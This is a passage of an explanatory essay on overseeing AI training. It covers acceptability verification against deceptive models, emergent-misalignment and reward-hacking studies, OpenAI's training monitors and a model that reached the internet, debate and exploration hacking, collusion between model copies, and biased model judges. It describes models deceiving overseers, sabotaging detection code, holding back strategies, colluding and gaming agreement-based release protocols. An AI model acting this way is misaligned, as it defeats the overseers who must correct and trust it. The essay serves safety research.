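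He describes three ways in which training could still produce a deceptive model. In one of them, training might go directly from the good zone to a model that fools the overseer. The overseer then approves of the model at every step, so the buffer condition has failed. Early experience could hide this risk because a weak model that starts to deceive does it badly. The overseer catches it each time, which makes it look as if there is a buffer. That apparent buffer disappears once the model is competent enough to deceive well from the start.

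The model might instead start deceiving clumsily, so that the overseer notices. Training then makes the deception harder to see until the overseer stops objecting. From outside, this looks like a successful repair. The buffer condition has failed here too, because the model should have failed the check while it was still honest. Hubinger therefore counts even obvious deception as part of the danger zone, although people might be able to correct it early in training.

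Finally, the model might fail the check while it is still honest, but training might make it deceptive anyway. In that case there is a buffer, but the gradient condition has failed.

A wider buffer gives the overseer more warning but can make the final model worse at its job, because developers have to reject the safe models in the buffer, and some of those may perform better than any model in the good zone. Suppose A required a model to follow a written procedure exactly. The model would be easy to oversee and would have to change a great deal before it became dangerous. But the model could never do anything its developers didn't already know how to specify, and Hubinger points out that people use machine learning because they can't specify everything. The check also has to use few enough resources to run throughout training.

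### Tools that need to work only on honest models

An overseer can't find out whether a model is myopic just by asking it. In 2022 Hubinger described a "transparency tech tree" with eight levels of tools for understanding what happens inside a network. Tools at the lowest level, which he calls best-case transparency, explain individual parts, for example by finding that one neuron responds to pictures of cats. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer questions about the whole network, such as whether any part of it detects cats. Finding one cat detector is far easier than showing that there are none, and most safety questions need worst-case transparency.

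Tools at higher levels also have to explain why training produced a feature, or stay accurate when training rewards the model for passing the check. Acceptability verification needs the sixth level, worst-case tools that stay accurate under training but may fail on deceptive models. Alone, these tools would be hard to use because nobody would know which models they worked on. The induction deals with this by starting from a model that isn't deceptive and never letting it become deceptive.

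The top two levels have to work on deceptive models as well. Hubinger expects this to be harder because a deceptive model would be an intelligent opponent, while the tools at the sixth level only have to withstand gradient descent, the simple procedure that adjusts the weights. A reader objected that training on the overseer's verdict would still produce models that only looked acceptable. Hubinger replied that as long as the model isn't deceptive, this is an overfitting problem, in which training exploits flaws in a test, and he thought it was solvable. But when he drew up the tech tree, he saw almost no progress on tools that keep working when a model is trained against them, even for single parts of a model.

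By the time the draft came out, he had come to think that better tools mattered more than an exact account of myopia. He noted that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself. He also thought that charting paths through a space of models wasn't necessarily a good way to understand what training favours. This casts serious doubt on the argument, because the buffer and gradient conditions are both claims about such paths.

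### Does training start from a safe model?

An untrained network lacks the knowledge to deceive anyone. But reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, now normally starts from a pretrained language model. That model has learned from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of how companies train and test AI. Hubinger already noted in the draft that safe initialization might fail in this case.

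A model can know about deception without being deceptive, so a pretrained model may still be a safe starting point. But people would need evidence that it is safe, since they could no longer appeal to its ignorance of deception. They could instead start the induction at the untrained network so that it covers pretraining. That would add a very large number of steps, and an overseer built from the model itself would be useless for the early ones.

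OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 already advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking them if they do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments in 2025 give some idea of how wide the buffer might be. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some of these recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

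Another version learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained that phrase, so an overseer who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. They reported a phase transition, meaning that the change happened within a short stretch of training.

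The buffer condition could still hold despite these results. The change took many training steps, and the version without a trigger was openly misaligned, so regular checks could have caught it. But those checks would have detected the misalignment only once it was present, and the induction requires a warning before then. The results also show that developers can't assume a small, narrow set of new training data will change a model only a little.

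Anthropic found a similar effect in late 2025, in a study that Hubinger worked on. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that normally means success. The model learned to exploit flaws in the grading like this, which is called reward hacking. At the same point in training, its scores on every measure of misalignment rose sharply. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time, although they had never trained it to sabotage anything.

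The cheating and the other misbehaviour appeared together, so an overseer who waited for clear signs of cheating might have been too late. If the cheating had come well before the rest, "never cheats the grader" would have been a promising acceptability condition.

Cheating was also an unreliable sign of what else the model would do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other misalignment disappeared. Betley and colleagues had likewise found that training on insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned if the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer-security class. In both studies the model produced much the same output but learned something different from it, which an overseer who looked only at the output could easily have missed.

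Anthropic's study also included a result close to the false repair Hubinger had described. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned on more complicated tasks that it carried out by itself. The model didn't have to hide anything for this to happen, since the safety training covered only chats. But an overseer who tested it only with chats would have concluded that the problem was gone.

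### Steering the model or stopping the run

Training a model against a monitor can teach the model to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect. This directly threatens the gradient condition, so some developers now keep certain evidence out of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not be given the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out as it works. The graders then can't reward reasoning for looking innocent, which should help keep it informative for the monitors that do read it.

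Hubinger wanted the overseer's verdict to steer training. In OpenAI's approach, people can leave the monitor's output out of the reward and pause the run when the monitor raises an alarm. The induction can work this way without the gradient condition. If Mₙ₊₁ fails the check, people go back to Mₙ, which passed, and change something before trying again. They still need a safe starting model, a reliable overseer and the buffer condition.

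Going back and trying again also selects for models that pass the monitor, though less strongly than training on the monitor's verdict would. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts go wrong, and the monitor passes every sound attempt but misses 5% of the bad ones. It then passes 100 sound attempts and 45 bad ones, so 31% of the attempts that pass are bad. Developers therefore have to find out why attempts go wrong instead of repeating them until one passes.

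The guidelines allow some detectors in the reward. They recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in the training environment, and a model could respond by learning exploits that the graders miss.

OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

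OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This containment limits the damage if the inductive step fails, but it doesn't support the step itself.

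### Looking inside models during training

OpenAI now examines the internals of its models while it trains them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the network's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, the model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

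Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this monitoring covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

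That is a quick response, but the model was already online. According to Help Net Security, the investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. These are signs that a model has already tried to misbehave. Acceptability verification requires the overseer to notice a change in the model before it is inclined to try.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, two of which are due to look more closely at training itself. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse model internals to monitor training runs. Apollo Research will examine training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, to test the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their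 developers' intentions. Apollo's question is close to the gradient condition, since it concerns the direction in which training pushes a model. But evidence from past runs can't guarantee that the next run will push in the same direction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect structure in a model as training adds it. If this worked, an overseer might notice a new aim forming before the model could act on it. The idea still needs research, and developers can't use it now.

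*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour can offer high reliability for superintelligent systems. Acceptability verification makes the job easier, because its tools never have to work on a deceptive model. But it requires a great many checks, so the chance of a wrong approval must be extremely small at each one. After a wrong approval, the model may be closer to the danger zone than the overseer believes, so the buffer condition no longer guarantees that the next step is safe.

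## Can two untrusted systems check each other?

Two untrusted systems can check each other if they compete and the one that is right can find the other's mistake. Step-by-step checks during training need an overseer whose approval people can rely on. In debate, by contrast, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so neither has to be honest as long as each tries to win. But the best theorem about debate covers only some kinds of argument, and nobody can yet guarantee that two models will actually compete.

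### One small claim out of 1,024

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models on a game in which one defends a claim, the other attacks it, and one's gain is the other's loss. When an argument is too long for the human judge to read, the defender divides it into smaller claims and the attacker picks one that looks false. The defender then divides that claim, and so on until the judge can assess what is left.

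*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large software change. The attacker says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation, and the attacker objects to a step that uses a library (a ready-made collection of code). The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

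Suppose the defender splits every claim in two, ten times over. The full argument ends in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small claims, and the judge reads one. An induction on the number of levels below a claim shows why one can be enough:

- Base case: with no levels left, the judge can see whether the claim is false.
- Inductive step: suppose the attacker can defeat any false claim with n levels below it. A false claim with n + 1 levels has at least one false half, because two true halves would make it true. The attacker picks a false half and, by the induction hypothesis, wins from there.

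A true answer survives because an honest defender can split it into true claims, which leaves the attacker nothing false to pick.

The inductive step needs an attacker that can find the false half, which is harder than knowing one exists. If only one of the 1,024 small claims is false and the attacker chooses correctly 99% of the time at each of the ten levels, it reaches that claim in 90% of debates. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the claim in 35% of debates. An attacker that guesses at every level has one chance in 1,024.

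According to Irving and colleagues, perfect play by the debaters would let a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that interactive proofs can handle. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that perfect play may be impossible in practice, because the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their debate rules avoid this, but require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious restriction, because a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

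### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest defender claims that RSA-2048, whose factors nobody has published, is prime. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the defender splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor.

The attacker knows this is wrong, because a quick test shows, without finding any factors, that RSA-2048 isn't prime. But the attacker can't tell which range contains the factor. Choosing correctly every time would lead it to the factor in about a thousand choices, and no one knows a practical way to find that factor. So the attacker has to guess, and the debate almost certainly ends on a range without the factor, where the defender is right.

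This is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can locate. A false half still exists at every level, but the attacker can't pick it out, so the inductive step fails. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

An attacker who says "one of these claims is wrong, but I don't know which" may be telling the truth, but a dishonest attacker can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge must either accept this complaint and reject sound arguments, or ignore it and accept obfuscated ones.

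### Putting probabilities on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, the attacker no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true and how errors in the parts might be correlated. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that part in turn, and Bob's new estimates have to be consistent with his old one. In the last round, human judgement decides the outcome. Alice gains if she named the direction of Bob's error correctly, gains more if the error was large, and loses if she named the wrong direction.

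Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, so an argument whose flaw she can't find no longer helps her.

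The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the argument, and let ρ measure how sensitive its conclusion is to errors in its parts.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-question and her argument has sensitivity of at most ρ, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power.

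With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice who can answer everything scores at least 1/16, or 0.0625. An Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly scores at most 0.05 + η. If η is below 0.0125, the honest Alice scores higher, so training that rewards Alice's score should favour correct answers.

The stability assumption is that if each part of an argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some small ρ. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of them do. Errors in 50 of those 200 would remove the majority. If a random 50 are wrong, each of the 200 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim certainly fails, so ρ is 4. Now take a proof with 300 steps, all of them necessary. If one random step is wrong, each has only a 1/300 chance of being wrong and the proof still certainly fails, so ρ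 is 300.

A dishonest Bob could therefore reject a correct 300-step proof by doubting each step very slightly. None of his estimates would be far enough from the truth for Alice to earn much by challenging it. With rewards set for a small ρ, a correct but unstable argument can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the soundness half doesn't need stability. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

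Bob's workload is a bigger difficulty than the phrase "comparable to their dishonest opponent" suggests. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way.

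An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. Three researchers who coauthored the July 2026 version found and fixed the error.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. The paper considers a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. To argue that only a limited share of the model's outputs are wrong, the safety case makes four claims.

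**Training has taught the models to play well.** The developer has to show that neither debater could do much better by playing differently. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, an attacker might never use a certain counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. The limit on errors holds only if the models don't do this, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. One of their ideas is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back, but her score could also hold steady because Bob was holding back.

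**Playing well means being right.** To support this claim, the developer compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every branch of the argument and has simulated human judges assess every small claim at the bottom. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and those answers have to be true. Obfuscated arguments could prevent the first. The second may fail because some truths have no step-by-step argument behind them, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment is worth running, or because some falsehoods have an argument that looks sound in every part. For example, a defender could use "safe" in different senses in different branches, and a judge who reads a single small claim wouldn't notice.

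**The model stays accurate in use.** While the model is in use, the developer assesses its every answer and action through debates and regularly retrains it on the results. This is an induction over time. The first two claims are the base case, and each round of retraining is supposed to keep the error rate below the limit. Because training continues during use, a model that planned to behave well only until training ended would have no end of training to wait for.

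Buhl and colleagues argue that the remaining errors can't do serious harm because, even assuming the worst about each one, successful sabotage would take many of them. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage needs ten bad actions in one run and the errors are independent, the chance in any run is about one in nine million. But a model that meant to sabotage the work wouldn't spread its errors out. It could behave perfectly for 99 runs and take 100 bad actions in the next, with the same average error rate.

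The developer therefore has to retrain the model soon enough to interrupt such a run, or catch the result with a later check. For that check, the developer trains a version of the model to look for false claims in the finished paper, runs several debates, and uses the paper only if it survives all of them.

The sketch doesn't cover work in which a few errors could be disastrous. Even for the setting it covers, Buhl and colleagues call the argument "not strong with current techniques". They want a guarantee against exploration hacking, as well as better evidence about people's systematic errors and about whether a model that answers honestly will also act safely.

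### How well do people judge debates?

A judge decides every debate, and the judge's predictable mistakes matter most. If a judge would wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an argument that rests on 1,024 true claims contains about ten that the judge would reject. An attacker that can predict which ones can steer the debate to one of them and defeat a true answer.

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince a judge, which was a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

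In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about texts that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debates. But Buhl and colleagues note that the benefit hasn't carried over to experiments in which the judges have roughly the same information as the debaters. That is a problem for overseeing very capable models, because a person may have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it.

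*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric sways human judges even when an opponent can answer it. In each debate, based on one of four detective stories, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. They gave these tricks to the truthful and the false side equally often. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

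The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a statistically significant effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

Speaking order seemed to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders were about equally common, judges were right roughly 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. But within each story, the same side always spoke first, so differences among the four stories may explain part of the gap. The researchers had also chosen the innocent person whom readers of each story found most suspicious as the second suspect.

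Liu and colleagues kept only versions of the tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they told the debaters to use them. The results therefore don't show how often models would learn such tricks on their own. The judges in this study also had to weigh two whole stories, which leaves more room for rhetoric than checking one small claim at the end of a long chain, as they would in recursive debate. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Debates that end in something a judge can look up, such as a version number, may therefore be much safer than debates that end in an overall impression.

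### When the rivals are copies

Debate usually means training a model to beat a copy of itself, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes. The scoring makes the copies opponents, but they may have goals other than a high score. Suppose both have the goal of getting people to believe a certain false claim. The copy that defends the claim argues well, and the copy that attacks it raises only a weak objection. If they swap sides often enough, each wins as many debates as it loses, so their average scores look the same as those of real opponents.

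Two untrusted systems could collude without exchanging messages, because each could predict the other by working out what it would do in the same position. Buhl and colleagues raise this possibility for separate runs of one system. They also warn that a model trained to imitate human judges might collude with the debaters.

Training pushes against this kind of collusion, because an attacker that exposed the false claim would win the debate, and training would reinforce what it did. But this can happen only if the attacker sometimes tries to expose the claim. Two copies that never try are exploration hacking, so a guarantee against exploration hacking would also protect against this collusion.

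The 2020 overview suggests giving each debater tools to examine the other's internals, so that it can win by showing the judge signs of deception. A debater could also question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Both methods would help a debater trying to expose its opponent, but a debater colluding with its opponent would have no reason to use them.

Using two different models makes both a shared aim and shared mistakes less likely. In the theorem about prover-estimator debate, however, Bob repeatedly consults Alice's own abilities, so he can draw on whatever she knows. A Bob built by another company might be more independent of Alice but less able to judge her arguments.

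### Is the group that agrees the honest one?

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) relies on differences between systems instead of competition. It puts several very different superintelligences in separate "boxes", where they can't talk to people or to one another. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned and assess the others' proofs, but can't see the others' assessments. A system gains reputation for correct assessments, and can leave its box when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

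The protocol decides which assessments are correct without human involvement. It looks for a "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every pair has agreed often enough, and treats that group's majority view as the truth. Negozio compares this with a professor whose students say a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Truthful students will agree, but liars who haven't planned an answer probably won't.

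A theorem supports the idea that untrusted systems can check each other. If honest systems make independent errors on 10% of items, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With ten systems, at least two of them honest, and an agreement threshold of 66%, 500 items are enough to identify the honest group with probability above 99%.

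The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Dishonest systems can agree far more than half the time without communicating. The simplest way is to approve everything, which makes them agree on every item. If six of the ten systems do this, they form a consistent group and every proof passes. They also gain reputation, because the protocol rewards agreement with the group. Negozio assumes that all the systems want to leave their boxes, which gives each of them a reason to approve everything.

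Shared errors cause the same problem among systems that are trying to be honest. Suppose six of ten systems learned from the same flawed material and all give the same wrong answers on 20% of items, while the other four make independent errors on 10%. The six always agree with one another, the four agree with one another 82% of the time, and a system from one group agrees with a system from the other 74% of the time. With an agreement threshold of 78%, the protocol finds both groups and chooses the larger. It would then treat the answers of systems that are right 80% of the time as the truth and penalise systems that are right 90% of the time.

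A deceptive system could also join an honest group. Suppose it deliberately gives the wrong answer on the 1% of items that matter most to it, and is as accurate as the honest systems on the rest. It would still agree with each of them about 81% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the 82% agreement between honest systems. One such system would usually lose the vote on those items, but several with the same aim could win it.

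Negozio replies that there are endless false meanings of "aligned" and only one true one, so isolated systems could converge only on the truth. This would work if dishonest systems picked their falsehoods at random, but systems with the same goal, or trained on the same texts, may well settle on the same one.

The proposal also includes a safeguard that depends less on agreement. Several separate groups of boxed systems would run at once, and each group's candidate for release would examine the other groups' records. Any candidate could block a release by reporting a fault, so one honest and competent candidate might be enough, whereas the consistent group needs an honest majority. But a dishonest candidate could also block releases, and each extra box adds another chance of escape.

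## How far can model judges be relied on, and how is that measured?

Model judges favour their own answers and tend to make the same mistakes, so their approval alone is weak evidence that a system is safe. But people can measure how wrong a judge is by labelling a random sample of its judgements, and then use its scores without assuming that it is honest or accurate. This works well for common faults but much less well for rare ones, and it can fail completely if a model recognises that it is being tested or if people can't recognise the faults.

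### Do judges favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and choose between pairs of summaries. If two models agreed about quality, the chances that each would pick its own summary over the other's would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

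GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those written by humans or other models 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own writing, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell accordingly. This suggests the models favoured some summaries because they recognised them as their own, though the researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove it.

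A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. To separate bias from justified preference, researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse than the answer it is compared with.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. A model that got a hard question wrong will often be unsure which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes choose its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses the other model's mistake as often as its own, it isn't favouring itself. When they reran experiments from four earlier papers with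 this control, about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

It is less clear how much of the effect remains after the correction. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, while its abstract gives the same figure for the results that stayed significant. On one set of open-ended tasks, the remaining preference was about zero for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters but 11.9 percentage points for one with 32 billion. So the correction doesn't remove self-preference in the larger models, which people are more likely to use as judges.

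In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. For each question, every model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If a judge ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the difference is two places.

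All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The margin was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model.

Random errors can't explain all of this. A judge that ranked answers at random would put poor answers higher than they deserved and good answers lower. That might partly explain the result for the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came near the bottom. But Claude Opus 5's answers already had the best average rank, and it ranked them higher still.

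Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the preference by only 0.09 places, and removing the marking criteria made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer, in which case hiding names won't make a judge impartial.

The result also depends on whether researchers measure scores or rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Its scores alone would have suggested a bias against its own answers. The doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rate their own answers more highly than other models do, but not how well any judge agrees with doctors.

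### Different models, same mistakes

The simplest remedy is to use a different model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may not be enough. It measures how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap beyond chance.

If two models are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, it is halfway between chance (82%) and perfect agreement (100%), so the models' similarity is 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

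Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

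*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen without favouritism. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. In one set of results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one time in three for random guessing.

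Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right. The weaker model also gets the other 20 questions wrong, but on 12 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge marks 72 of its answers right when only 60 are. A stronger model might get 95 right, including all 80 that the judge knows. The judge would mark the other 15 correct answers wrong. A model that checks its successor may likewise reject the successor's improvements and approve the mistakes they share.

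Both 2025 studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues saw this trend across 130 models. They found that a strong model gained more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two made different mistakes, which suggests that training a successor gets harder as models become more alike.

An overseer might hope to solve the problem with a panel of judges. Suppose k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

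effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

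*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. On a second dataset, built for safety training, their average accuracy was only 71%, and their majority vote was correct 68% of the time.

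Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the number of effective votes on the first dataset doubled to 3.8. The combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting alone were right 93.3%.

Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to err on the same 3%. Hossain and colleagues ran the five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, which gave them a panel of ten judges. Changing some official answers at random barely affected the panel's correlation. But those models made many real errors, and a few wrong official answers could matter much more for judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

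Models also share errors on other kinds of task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

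These measurements support Catalini and colleagues' prediction that shared blind spots would make AI checks of AI look more reliable than they are. A second model judge still adds some evidence, but an overseer who multiplies the odds as if the two judges' errors were independent will be far too confident.

### Can a model correct itself by trying again?

A model might also act as its own judge by repeatedly reviewing and revising an answer. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this with three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 144 runs, a model revised its answer ten times. In half the runs, it worked only from its previous answer. In the other half, it also got one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third revision.

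Without a check, the share of the text that the models changed in each revision fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two revisions to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. After an outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%.

These figures measure changes in wording, which would also shrink if a model had already reached the right answer. DeVilling therefore looked at accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks. In the unchecked runs, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were mostly settling on a wording. The 28% rise in the checked runs shows that the models changed their answers more, but not that the answers improved.

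This is one researcher's preprint about models that were already small and cheap in 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current models revise their work. But it agrees with a 2023 result from Jie Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's score on grade-school maths problems fell after it reviewed its own answers without outside feedback, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

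### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

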